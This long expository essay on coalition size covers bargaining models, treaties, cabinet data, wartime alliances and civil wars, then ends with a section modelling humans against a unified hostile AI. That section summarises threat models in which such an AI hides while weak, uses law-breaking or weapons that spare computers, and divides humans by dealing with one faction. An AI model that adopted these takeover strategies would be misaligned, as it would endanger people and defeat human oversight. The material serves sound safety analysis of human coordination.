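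The grand coalition can also form when a newcomer adds only a little, as long as he accepts only a little. In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) studied bargaining in which proposers are chosen at random and only one team can form. As the players become more patient, an efficient stationary equilibrium, if there is one, must lead to the division in the core with the highest product of payoffs. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by itself. Suppose A and B can produce 80 together, C can raise this to 90, and no other group can produce anything. An equal division would give each player 30, but A and B could then do better without C. Any division in the core gives A and B at least 80 together, so the highest product comes from giving them 40 each and C the remaining 10, which is exactly what he adds.

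The main objection to these models is that they treat the first agreement as final. A pair that produces 60 could later invite the third player in and share the additional 12 with him, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't. If players can keep renegotiating, they may end up in a coalition of everyone, though the first two will have secured most of the gain by agreeing first. Small coalitions are more likely to stay small when an agreement is hard to reopen or when the excluded player is no longer around to join.

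The models also assume that outsiders have no effect on what a coalition earns, and that the coalition has no effect on what outsiders earn. Ray and Vohra dropped this assumption in a 1999 paper. They began with three firms that sell the same product and can merge in any combination. If firms merge and restrict their output, the price rises, and firms outside the merger benefit too.

Suppose the demand curve is straight, all firms have the same constant unit cost, and a monopoly would earn 36. Two independent sellers would then earn 16 each, and three would earn 9 each. If three firms merge and split the profit equally, each gets 12. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would get 16 and they would get 8 each. But the other two could get 9 each by separating, so the firm that left would also end up with 9, less than the 12 it would have earned by staying.

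With six firms, the grand coalition gives each firm 6. If one leaves and the other five stay together, the firm that left gets 16 and the five get 3.2 each. The five stay together because they would get only 2.9 each if they all separated. A second firm won't leave either, because the remaining four would then do better by separating, and the second firm would also get 2.9. The first firm can therefore leave safely. As with the two pairs of allies, the outcome depends on how the others respond when someone leaves. This assumes that firms correctly predict the whole chain of reactions. A firm that misjudged the other five could end up with 2.9 instead of 6.

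### Outsiders who prefer to stay out

Countries that share a fishery or the climate face a problem like that of the six firms. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no higher authority can enforce a treaty between states. States can refuse to join or withdraw after joining, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to stay.

Suppose ten countries can each cut their pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and is worth 1 to every country, including that one. No country will cut on its own. If all ten do, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gets 9.

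Members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group. Each member's cut is worth 1 to every member, so cutting benefits the group only if it has at least four members. In a treaty of four, each member gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 4. No member leaves, because the other three would stop cutting and everyone would get 0. In a treaty of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member who left would get 4 because the other four would keep cutting. The only treaty that lasts therefore has four members.

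This treaty resembles a minimal winning coalition because it would collapse if any member left. But it is small because outsiders prefer to free ride, not because the members exclude them. If a fifth country joined, each of the four members would gain 1, but the new member's own payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5.

With 100 countries instead of ten, the lasting treaty would still have four members, who would get 0.5 each, although all 100 could get 96.5 each if everyone cut. Using two more elaborate models, one of them an infinitely repeated game, Barrett similarly found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

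In the ten-country example, the members could declare that the treaty will end if even one country refuses to join. If everyone believed this, each country would get 6.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, so all ten would join. But if one refused anyway, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, so a country thinking of refusing has good reason to doubt the threat. In Barrett's repeated game, countries must still want to carry out a punishment when they have the chance to renegotiate.

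Another possible objection is that the example leaves out everything else countries do with one another. The FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, reports more than 140 international environmental agreements by 1991, excluding bilateral ones. This shows that states often sign treaties, though not that the treaties achieve much, which is what Barrett's argument is about. But states can offer members other advantages or penalise outsiders. In the example, a country always gives up 2.5 by joining a working treaty, so a trade penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders would bring everyone in.

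Barrett considered this remedy in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, in his view, but restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible. In the ten-country example, nine members gain only 1 each by bringing in the tenth. If each would lose more than that by restricting trade with it, they would be better off letting it stay out. Barrett therefore recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead of one treaty that covers everything.

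## Coalition sizes in parliaments, wars and civil wars

Cabinets are the easiest coalitions to count, because the parties and their seats are public and a majority in parliament is usually enough to keep a government in office. Ministries are also clearly spoils for the coalition's members to divide, so if the size principle holds anywhere outside the laboratory, it should hold for cabinets.

### How often cabinets have no spare parties

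Improta classified 698 cabinets from 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021. He counted a party as a member of a cabinet if it held ministries, and a cabinet as winning if its member parties had a majority in the lower house.

| Type of cabinet | Share of all cabinets |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31.0% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| Single-party majority | 16.5% |
| Single-party minority | 13.4% |
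| Multi-party minority | 10.5% |

In an earlier count covering 17 countries, Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade (2008) put minimal winning coalitions at 30.5%. According to Riker's theorem, only minimum winning coalitions occur, which is clearly wrong as a description of cabinets.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that there is pressure towards small coalitions. Single-party majorities also fit the principle, although they are an easy test because they have no partner to drop. Together with minimal winning coalitions, they make up 45% of cabinets. Oversized coalitions make up 31%, and the other 24% are minority cabinets, which have too few seats rather than too many.

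Whether these figures are low also depends on how often minimal coalitions would form by chance. In the four-party parliament, four of the eight winning coalitions are minimal. Adding two tiny parties whose votes never change who wins would raise the number of winning coalitions to 32, but still only four would be minimal. Parties that picked a winning coalition at random would then form a minimal one an eighth of the time. In Improta's data, about 48% of majority coalitions are minimal. That suggests parties do avoid partners they don't need, though they may do so because they dislike them rather than to keep more ministries.

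The averages conceal large differences between countries. Minimal winning coalitions made up almost 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany, 60% in Iceland, 40% in Ireland, and none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. In Malta, one of the two main parties normally wins a majority alone, but Switzerland is a real exception to the expectation that parties form minimal winning coalitions. Its largest parties have shared the government since 1959 under the "magic formula". One common explanation is that Swiss parties outside the government can force a referendum on a new law by collecting signatures. A bare majority in parliament may therefore not be enough to win, and the losers have a reason to organise.

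### Ministries follow seats

Parties in a coalition government usually divide the ministries in proportion to the seats they contribute. Political scientists call this Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who proposed in 1961 that coalition partners expect shares in line with their resources. If A and D from the four-party parliament formed a government with 26 ministries, A would get 21 and D would get 5.

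Some ministries matter much more than others, so a simple count of posts can mislead. *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (Bucur 2016) took the importance of each post into account and found that both large and small parties tend to get their fair share.

Gamson's law is hard to reconcile with the idea that parties are rewarded for their ability to turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In the parliament with parties of 47, 46, 5 and 2 seats, the party with 5 seats is as useful a partner as the party with 46. But if those two governed together, the smaller one would get only about a tenth of the ministries under Gamson's law. The law also conflicts with Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which the party that makes the proposal keeps far more than its partners.

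It also makes oversized cabinets more puzzling, because an unnecessary partner still takes its full share. If A and D let C into their government, A's share of the ministries would fall from 81% to 58%. A party would accept this only if it got something besides ministries.

### Governments without a majority

Nearly a quarter of the governments in Improta's data held office without a majority. These minority cabinets are a different problem for Riker's theory, which holds that a group that cannot win has nothing to divide.

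Some minority cabinets have a winning coalition in practice, because a party outside the cabinet agrees to support them in confidence votes and on the budget in return for policy concessions. According to The Loop's *It’s time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, more than half of all minority cabinets in the 2010s had a public, written agreement of this kind. If we count the supporting party as a member, the coalition is winning, though that party takes no ministries. This resembles McKelvey and Smith's exception for a member who takes none of the spoils, except that here the coalition needs the member and gives it policy concessions.

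Unlike a ministry, a policy can benefit every party that wants it. Parties that want different laws still compete, but their conflict depends on how far apart their aims are, so a coalition may need to compromise very little to add a partner with similar aims.

Other minority cabinets have no permanent ally and look for votes one bill at a time. They can survive if their opponents cannot agree on a replacement. In *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, Crombez (1994) built a model in which the type of government depends on the largest party's size and position. The model predicts an oversized coalition when that party is small and far from the centre, then a minimal winning coalition and finally a minority government as the party becomes larger and more central. A large party in the centre is in a strong position because the parties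 on either side of it may each prefer its policies to the other's.

### What counts as a member

Denmark shows how much these results depend on definitions. In Improta's data, minimal winning coalitions make up only a marginal share of Danish cabinets. But *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments* (Damgaard 1969) found that nearly all winning coalitions formed there between 1906 and 1968 were minimal.

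The main difference is that Damgaard counted supporting parties. He had some reason to, because these parties voted almost the same way as the government on its bills in the voting records he used for the 1940s and 1950s.

Damgaard also had to decide what Riker meant by a member. If each member of parliament counts separately, the winning coalition had exactly the seats it needed in four election periods and between one and nine too many in the others. He did not think uncertainty could explain the extra seats, because Danish parties were so disciplined that everyone knew how many votes each would deliver. But a party that brings 20 seats when a government needs 15 cannot leave out the other five, so he also checked whether the parties had formed the smallest majority they could. They usually had, but not in 1920, 1957 or 1968. Every case in this group fit only when he treated the party as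 the member and asked whether the coalition could still win without any one of its parties.

The third definition is sensible for disciplined parties, but Damgaard chose it after seeing that the first two did not fit. He also excluded several small parties that none of the four main ones would accept as a partner, and periods with no winning coalition, such as those after the 1950 and 1964 elections, when minority governments had no permanent support.

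Even if every coalition that forms is minimal, size alone doesn't determine which one will form. Damgaard noticed that Danish coalitions had always followed a fixed order of parties, roughly from left to right, so that Social Democrats and Conservatives never governed together. Adding this rule left at most two possible coalitions after each election. In 1968 the Radicals could have formed the smallest available majority with the Social Democrats, but they joined the Liberals and Conservatives because they thought the Social Democrats had moved too close to the Socialists.

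Damgaard found more direct support in an earlier episode. The Reform-Liberal Party held about two-thirds of the seats between 1901 and 1905, and around the end of that period its leaders expelled a group that later became the Radical party. The remaining members were just enough for a majority. Riker thought this behaviour would be the best evidence for his law, but Damgaard mentions it only briefly and does not examine why the leaders expelled the group.

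### Unity governments

Denmark also had all-party governments during the German occupation. A new one took office after the liberation in May 1945 and lasted barely half a year. The parties disagreed on practically every major issue, and ministers described the government as a debating society. A Liberal minority government replaced it, with support from the Conservatives and Radicals, and the three parties together had exactly enough seats for a majority.

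The timing and the new coalition's size both fit Riker's theory. But the parties seem to have quarrelled over policy, which they had put aside during the occupation, and Damgaard gives no sign that any of them wanted a larger share of the ministries.

In Britain, the Conservatives and their allies already had a large majority in the House of Commons when Winston Churchill brought Labour and the Liberals into his government in May 1940. The few members left out included those of the Independent Labour Party, which opposed the war, and the only Communist. Including Labour improved Britain's chance of winning the war, because Churchill needed the trade unions' cooperation in producing weapons. He made the union leader Ernest Bevin minister of labour.

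The coalition ended in May 1945, two weeks after the victory in Europe. Churchill wanted it to continue until the defeat of Japan, but Labour refused and went on to win the July election. Labour, which the Conservatives did not need for a majority, left because it could hope to govern alone. Under the size principle, we would instead expect the Conservatives to have expelled Labour once they no longer needed it.

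Israel's emergency government was much less inclusive. Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition had 64 of the 120 seats in parliament when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Within a week, Benny Gantz's National Unity alliance had added 12 seats, and Gantz had joined a small war cabinet. Yair Lapid, the leader of the opposition, stayed out and objected to the far-right ministers in the government. Parties that mainly represent Arab citizens also stayed out. The alliance split in March 2024, when Gideon Sa'ar took his four members out of the government after failing to get a seat in the war cabinet. Gantz resigned that June, complaining that Netanyahu had no plan for Gaza after the war. The coalition therefore shrank while the war was still going on.

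Sa'ar's departure looks like a dispute over spoils, because a war cabinet stops being useful if everybody is in it. The others who left these governments did so by choice. A common danger gave parties a reason to admit partners they did not need for a majority, but they still disagreed about what to do.

These are a few prominent cases, and wars in which parties failed to unite would attract less attention. Economic danger allows a wider comparison. Improta found that minimal winning and oversized cabinets were about equally common between 1945 and 1969, when Western Europe was growing quickly, but that oversized ones were more common in 1970–89 and 2008–21, which he treated as periods of economic trouble. He suggests that parties want to share the blame in hard times. The evidence is weak, because each period lasted more than a decade and party systems also changed in other ways. Shared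 blame still matters for the theory, because an extra partner who takes some of the blame makes the others better off, whereas one who takes some of the spoils makes them worse off.

### Allies after victory

Riker thought wars provided some of the best evidence for his principle. An alliance that destroys its enemy becomes a coalition of everyone, which he considered worthless. He expected the victors to keep thinking in zero-sum terms for some time and so turn on each other. He concluded from the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory".

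In war, winning means defeating the enemy by force, and no rule sets how much force is enough. The gains are partly spoils, such as territory and reparations, and partly the shared benefit of peace.

Davis's *Victims of Success?* tested the claim on five victorious great-power alliances. Its main target was balance-of-power theory, which also predicts that allies will split, because they become each other's most dangerous rivals once their enemy is gone. Davis counted an alliance as split if members formed new alliances against one another, or if they failed to divide the gains because each feared the other would get more.

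| Defeated power | Main victors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1814–15 | Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia | They renewed their alliance in 1815 and admitted France in 1818 |
| Russia, 1855–56 | Austria, Britain, France | They signed a joint guarantee of the peace settlement |
| Denmark, 1864 | Austria, Prussia | They divided the conquered duchies in 1865 and were at war by 1866 |
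| Germany, 1918 | Britain, France, United States | Britain and France quarrelled over reparations but signed the Locarno treaties in 1925 |
| Germany, 1945 | Britain, Soviet Union, United States | They divided Germany, and the two western powers then allied against the Soviet Union |

Davis concluded that only the last alliance fits the prediction, and only partly. The victors over Napoleon fit Riker's prediction especially badly, because they enlarged their coalition by admitting the country they had defeated. They left France with roughly its borders of 1790. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, argued against taking more land because doing so might provoke France without any assurance that the allies would unite to resist it.

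The best evidence for Riker comes from the winter of 1814–15, when the victors over Napoleon were dividing Poland and Saxony. In January, Austria and Britain signed a secret alliance with France against Prussia and Russia. Taken alone, that alliance looks like a clear example of the size principle. But the powers compromised in February, before Napoleon escaped from Elba, and their cooperation survived in some form until the Crimean War.

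Some historians think the long wars had changed what governments wanted. In a paper on the Concert of Europe, the system of cooperation set up after the wars, Slantchev accepts that the powers behaved very differently from those of the eighteenth century. But he argues that one can explain this without assuming their preferences changed, and he looks at how they could enforce the settlement. If he is right, a coalition of former rivals can last because its members have reason to believe one another's promises, even if they still want the same things.

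Davis is less convincing about Austria and Prussia. He argues that their war in 1866 was really over who would control a united Germany, not over the duchies. That is true, but control of Germany was also a prize that only one of them could have, so the war is good evidence that rivalry can destroy an alliance. It is not good evidence for Riker's claim about total war, because Denmark was a small opponent and its defeat did not leave the two allies alone in Europe.

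The First World War also gives Riker more support than Davis allows. Italy's prime minister walked out of the peace conference in April 1919 because the allies would not give Italy the port of Fiume, and the United States Senate rejected the peace treaty. Britain and France did stay on good terms, as Davis says. When France occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, Britain disapproved but did not oppose it. Both governments still regarded Germany as the main threat, which suggests the war had not removed their common enemy as completely as Riker's argument requires.

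### Rival explanations for the Cold War

The alliance of 1945 did break up, but several theories predicted that. Allies may part once they achieve their aim, because an alliance takes resources to maintain. They may lack institutions that give them other reasons to cooperate. A revolution may bring to power a government that rejects the old commitments, which is why Russia left the First World War. Allies with different ideologies may cooperate only while they face a greater danger. They may also disagree about the rules of the peace, such as whether the countries they have freed may choose their own governments.

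Davis thinks the last two explain the Cold War best. The United States did not try to deny the Soviet Union a share of the gains. At Yalta in February 1945, Franklin Roosevelt offered it territory and influence in East Asia in return for joining the war against Japan. Later that year, the American secretary of state was still willing to let Moscow direct the foreign policies of its neighbours if they could hold free elections. The two countries split when Joseph Stalin insisted on communist governments.

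Davis doubts that the Cold War would have happened if the Soviet Union had been an established democracy, but he admits that the split has more explanations than are needed to account for it. Britain's choice of partner is still evidence against the simplest theories. Britain sided with the United States, the stronger of the other two powers, although this contributed to the loss of its empire. A country that cared only about its share would have had reason to prefer the weaker partner.

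Defenders of Riker could reply that the other alliances broke up later. Davis rejects this argument unless someone explains the delay, because every alliance ends eventually. The argument has the same weakness as blaming every oversized cabinet on poor information.

NATO's growth since the Cold War is another test. When Davis wrote, many scholars expected the alliance to decline without a Soviet enemy, but it grew from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 in 2024. The Cold War was not a total war, and Russia remained a possible threat, but the growth is what Olson would expect from an alliance that mainly provides protection.

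### Alliances in civil wars

Riker's theory assumes that everyone accepts the rules for winning. Leftwich and Laws (2012) argue in *Riker in the Tropics* that this assumption limits the theory's use in countries with weak or competing institutions. In a civil war, armed groups are often fighting over what the rules will be, and no court can make the winners keep a promise to share power.

Fotini Christia nevertheless put minimum winning coalitions at the centre of her book *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012). She argued that each group wants to win with as few allies as possible, so that it gets a large share of political control afterwards. It also has to worry that a stronger ally will turn on it after victory, much as P had to worry about Q. When one group gains or loses strength on the battlefield, the best alliance changes, and groups switch sides. Leaders then justify the new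 alliance by appealing to a shared religion, ethnicity or history, which they can usually find.

Her main cases were Afghanistan and Bosnia, and she also tested the argument on 53 civil wars with more than two sides. Afghanistan shows why ethnicity alone is a poor explanation for alliances, because commanders there changed allies while their ethnic identities stayed the same. In 1992 the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum helped the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud take Kabul. In January 1994 Dostum joined the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar in attacking Massoud. After the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996, Dostum and Massoud became allies again.

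In Bosnia, Croats and Bosniaks began the war as allies against the Serbs in 1992, fought each other in 1993 and made peace in March 1994. A faction of Bosniaks in the north-west sided with the Serbs. The disputed land was divisible, which fits Christia's argument. But the United States pressed the Croats and Bosniaks to reunite, so the local balance of power was not the only influence on alliances.

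Frequent switching between alliances is good evidence that power matters, but weaker evidence that groups want the smallest winning alliance. Nobody can count the strength needed to win a civil war the way they can count seats in a parliament, so it is easy to decide after a victory that the winners had just enough strength to win. The alliance against the Taliban could equally have been an attempt to survive. It included almost every major rival of the Taliban, and by 2001 it still held only a small part of the country.

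In a later study of Syria, *Networks of Cooperation* (2019), Emily Kalah Gade, Michael Gabbay, Mohammed Hafez and Zane Kelly found that similar ideologies were the main influence on which rebel groups worked together. This does not necessarily contradict Christia. Rebels can carry out an attack together without agreeing on who will rule afterwards, and they may choose partners for a battle differently from those they expect to share a state with.

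## How united humans would have to be against a unified AI

Humans have never fought a war against a unified AI, so the evidence on how many of them would have to unite comes from models. In these models, the number depends mostly on how strong the AI is compared with all humans combined. If the AI is weak, humans can split into several groups that ignore one another and still keep most of their influence. If it is as strong as all humans combined, each further split makes their defeat more likely.

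### Copying a weaker opponent

In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, imagined players who divide a fixed total of 1, which can represent all the influence anyone will have over the future. Each player picks an action, and the actions determine each player's share, which is never less than 0. The rules treat all players alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The shares may also depend on something nobody knows in advance, such as which resources will turn out to be valuable.

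Suppose there are 100 players, each representing an equal amount of strength. A unified AI controls 10 of them and humans control 90. The AI follows a policy, a possibly random rule that gives each of its ten players an action. The humans can split into nine groups of ten, and each group can follow the AI's policy independently. The rules treat all ten groups alike, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and the humans can expect nine tenths. They don't have to know which resources will be valuable, because each human group does as well on average as the AI whichever resources those turn out to be.

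Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. For example, if the AI controls 30 players and humans control 70, the humans can form two groups of 30 that copy the AI's strategy, and the remaining ten can do anything. The AI and the two copies can each expect the same share, at most a third, so the humans can expect at least two thirds. This is slightly less than their proportional share because the players don't divide evenly into groups of 30. If the AI controls 40 players, the humans can form only one group of that size, and the theorem guarantees them only half. If it controls more than half, the theorem guarantees them nothing.

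The nine human groups in the first example never have to cooperate with one another. Taylor noted that the members of each group need to coordinate only as well as the minority does. A coalition of everyone is therefore unnecessary, but each group still has to be as united as the AI, which is hard for ten separate players if the AI is a single system.

Another of Taylor's games shows what happens when the humans are less united. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number share the whole prize. If the AI's ten players all pick the same number and the 90 humans pick at random, the AI will almost always have the largest group and take everything. If the humans form nine groups of ten, and the members of each group all pick the same random number, all ten groups are equally likely to win.

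Eleven humans who agree on a number outnumber the AI's ten players and take the whole prize, and the other 79 humans get almost nothing if they keep picking at random. But a group of twelve could beat the eleven, and so on until one group has 51 members, who may all be human or include some of the AI's players. No other group can outnumber that one, and a 52nd member would only reduce the others' shares. Taylor used this game to show that a majority can sometimes get nearly everything, but the game also gives the majority Riker's reason to add no more members than it needs.

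### A majority that gains by dropping a member

Stuart Armstrong replied to Taylor that a coalition with 60% of the players sometimes cannot get more than half of the total, however cleverly it plays. He illustrated this with a five-player game.

Five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays 1, and those who picked the less common colour split the money equally. Two players act together against the other three, with one of the pair picking red and the other blue. If all three opponents pick blue, the four blue players pay 1 each to the one red player, so the pair gains 4 and pays 1, ending up 3 ahead. The trio does better if one member picks red and two pick blue. The three blue players then pay 1 each and the two red players get 1.5 each, which leaves the pair 0.5 ahead and the trio 0.5 behind. Swapping red and blue in the trio's picks gives the same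 results, so the trio loses even if it sees the pair's choices first.

Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns this game into one of Taylor's games. The trio then gets (3 − 0.5)/5, or half of the total, although it has 60% of the players.

Suppose the trio has picked one red and two blues and agreed to share its loss equally, so each member loses about 0.17. The red member and one of the blue members can abandon the third. Together they gain 1.5 and lose 1, so each comes out 0.25 ahead if they split the net gain equally, while the third loses 1. They are copying the pair, without anyone in the trio having to change colour. They gain because they no longer compensate the third member for his loss.

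The third player can do little about it. The other four players are split evenly between the two colours, so whichever one he picks becomes the more common. The original pair doesn't want him either, because the three of them would face two opponents who could use the pair's own tactic against them. His best chance is to win over one of the two who abandoned him. If he and this partner pick different colours, they will earn 0.5 together, so he can offer 0.3 and keep 0.2. That leaves a different player out, and partners can keep changing, as in Shepsle's analysis.

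If we think of the pair as a unified AI and the trio as the humans, the humans have a reason to drop one of their own during the contest, not only after they have won. Dropping him doesn't help the AI, which is 0.5 ahead either way. But the game is peculiar because it penalizes players for making the more common choice, and the trio's third member is a burden because he has nobody to pair up with. In a version with seven players, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three, since the four can split evenly between the colours. It is hard to say whether real competition for influence produces many members like the trio's third.

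### Whether humans could copy an AI

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's theorem to a world in which an AI with goals opposed to ours controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The humans could form 99 groups, each acquiring influence as effectively as the AI, and could then expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

This works only if humans can do what the AI does. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument about board games. The assumption is that for every strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that brings it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can use it for many different goals, as with money or land. The humans would have AIs of their own, which would have to do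 what their owners want, so the argument assumes that people have largely solved the alignment problem.

Christiano told Wei Dai, one of his critics, that he was making the assumption only for the sake of argument, and he listed many ways it could fail. For example, AIs may coordinate with one another more easily than humans do.

Part of his answer to this kind of problem is that humans can copy cooperation too. *The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses people who prefer to work with others who share their values. Rivals can copy this if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. In the example with 99 human groups, each group controls as many resources as the AI and can favour its own members in the same way. But the members must trust one another enough to do so, an advantage a single AI would have from the start.

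Christiano also thought that some strategies could not be copied. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvres might help one set of values and be useless to another. He suggested that people would then need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

Christiano recognised that a majority can stop the minority rather than just copy it. Humans with 99% of the world's resources could work together to shut the AI down. Unlike copying, this requires the groups to cooperate, which gives them a reason to ask how many of them are needed.

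Taylor herself saw a difficulty with copying. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, including its location, so a human group could not simply repeat the AI's actions. The group would need to work out how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, then apply the same method to the group's own circumstances, and Taylor did not think it was obvious how to do this.

Dai doubted that people would understand a sufficiently complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He saw a conflict between AIs that respect what their users currently want, even when those users are mistaken, and AIs that compete well over the long run. Christiano replied that people would not have to give detailed orders. They could tell an AI to acquire influence on their behalf and make sure they stayed in control of it, and the AI would know as well as its rivals which resources are useful.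 Dai was not convinced, partly because Christiano had earlier described AIs that follow much narrower wishes. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to a hostile AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Such mistaken defections could shrink the human majority even if nobody was excluded from it.

Other critics reject the premise that the total is fixed. In a real conflict, the sides might destroy what they are fighting over, which gives an advantage to the side that minds this less. Suppose A and B each value their own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of victory and otherwise ruins both sides. If A waits, B has the same three options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

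B would attack, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. For A, attacking is therefore worth 1.8, waiting is worth 1.2 and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders, although the two sides are equally strong and A could have attacked first. This is a problem for the assumption, but a smaller one if the AI would kill everyone, because A would attack if B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to it.

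Humans could in theory copy an AI's plan for a surprise attack, but they would have to know that the AI was a threat, and an AI with few resources would have good reason to hide. Some weapons also threaten only one side. A pandemic, for example, kills people but leaves computers intact. For these reasons, some critics think a hostile group with far less than 1% of the world's resources would have a good chance of winning.

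*ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that AIs defending humans would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could break it. The hostile AI might also need to win in only one area, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or physical infrastructure, to defeat the defenders overall. If humans had a 90% chance of holding each of these three areas, independently of the others, they would have only a 73% chance of holding all three.

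The same logic can make a small human group indispensable. If the AI could launch a decisive attack from any country that failed to guard its laboratories or data centres, a coalition that left out one such country could not be sure of winning, however many resources it had. Every country would then be as indispensable as the party with 10 seats when the quota was 91.

### Blocs that fight one at a time

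In Taylor's games, all players act together in a single contest. In Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), the parts of a divided side instead fight one after another. Park and Tegmark model a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing humans and a rival movement, backed by AI companies, that wants to allow it. The mathematics also applies to a conflict between human blocs and a unified AI, though they did not design it for that.

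Each side divides its total strength equally among its parts. One part from each side fights at a time, and each part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The winning side advances, and the losing side's next part fights. A side can win back lost ground, and the conflict ends when one side has no ground left.

Suppose humans are together as strong as the AI but divided into two blocs. Each bloc is half as strong as the AI, so it wins a battle one time in three. If the first bloc wins, the AI has no reserves and the humans win the war. If the first bloc loses, the second must fight. It also has a one-in-three chance, and a win only restores the starting position. If q is the humans' chance of winning the war, then q = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3 × q), which gives 3/7, or about 0.43, compared with 0.5 for a single human bloc.

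For m human blocs and an AI that is s times as strong as all humans together, the formula is q = (1 − (sm)ᵐ)/(1 − (sm)ᵐ⁺¹). If sm is exactly 1, this becomes m/(m + 1). The formula gives the humans the following chances of winning:

| Human blocs | AI a quarter as strong | AI half as strong | AI equally strong | AI twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
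| 3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak opponent, a second bloc can improve the humans' chances, because it is still strong enough to win most of its battles and gives them another chance if the first bloc loses.

The results are closer to Taylor's than they first appear. Suppose the AI has a tenth of all strength, so s is 1/9. Nine human blocs, each as strong as the AI, would win 90% of the time, which matches the nine tenths of influence that Taylor's theorem guarantees them. One united bloc would also win 90% of the time, and four blocs would win about 98% of the time. Twenty blocs, each less than half as strong as the AI, would win only 45% of the time. In both models, division does humans little harm as long as each bloc is about as strong as the AI.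 If the AI is as strong as all humans together, only a coalition of everyone meets that condition.

If defeat means extinction, however, people who would accept losing a tenth of their influence might not accept a 10% chance of defeat, so they may want to be more united than Taylor's theorem requires.

The numbers also depend on how much luck there is in a battle, which Park and Tegmark's more general formula lets vary. Halving the randomness lowers the chance of two blocs against an equally strong AI from 0.43 to 0.24, while a single bloc still has an even chance. If the stronger side always won, two blocs would have no chance. A defender's advantage, however, helps divided humans. If fighting on its own ground raised the second bloc's chance of winning a battle from one in three to two in three, the humans would win the war 60% of the time, more often than if they were united. This is partly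 because the model gives a single bloc no ground of its own to fall back on.

Whether humans would have to fight one at a time is a separate question. One of Park and Tegmark's historical examples is Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97. With 38,000 troops, he faced 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, but he kept the two armies apart, forced the Piedmontese to surrender and then beat the Austrians. In North Africa in 1941, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support one another. Park and Tegmark chose these examples because they fit, but both show that a smaller force can sometimes arrange to fight its enemies one at a time, as the model describes.

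An opponent may also be able to create the divisions it exploits. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) presents a model in which an agent cannot lie to its rivals or interfere directly in their relationship, but can still divide two of them by rewarding one and attacking the other. An AI could similarly divide humans by making a deal with one faction.

### Why blocs might refuse to unite

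Park and Tegmark also asked whether members of a divided movement would choose to unite. Each member loses c immediately by uniting. If the movement wins, each member gets a benefit, b, in every later period. Members discount the future at a rate r, so the whole stream of benefits is worth b/(eʳ − 1) today. Any member can veto the union, so it goes ahead only if everyone expects to gain.

A member supports uniting if the value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is at least as great as what the member gives up by uniting. When two human blocs face an equally strong AI, uniting raises their chance of winning from 3/7 to 1/2, an increase of 1/14. Victory must therefore be worth at least 14 times as much to each member as what that member gives up. With five blocs, the increase is 0.30, so victory needs to be worth only a little more than three times as much.

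Park and Tegmark derived five causes of disunity from this condition:

- Myopic members care too little about the future. With two blocs and a discount rate of 5% per period, a member will unite if the benefit per period is at least 0.72 times the cost. If the rate is 50%, the benefit has to be more than nine times the cost.
- Naive members underestimate how much they would lose if the other side won.
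- Collaborationist members think that they would be better off if the other side won, so they refuse even if uniting costs them nothing.
- Defeatist members think that the other side is too strong for unity to matter. If they believe an AI is 100 times as strong as all humans, uniting two blocs raises their chance of winning only from about 0.5% to 1%.
- Complacent members think the other side is so weak that they will win anyway.

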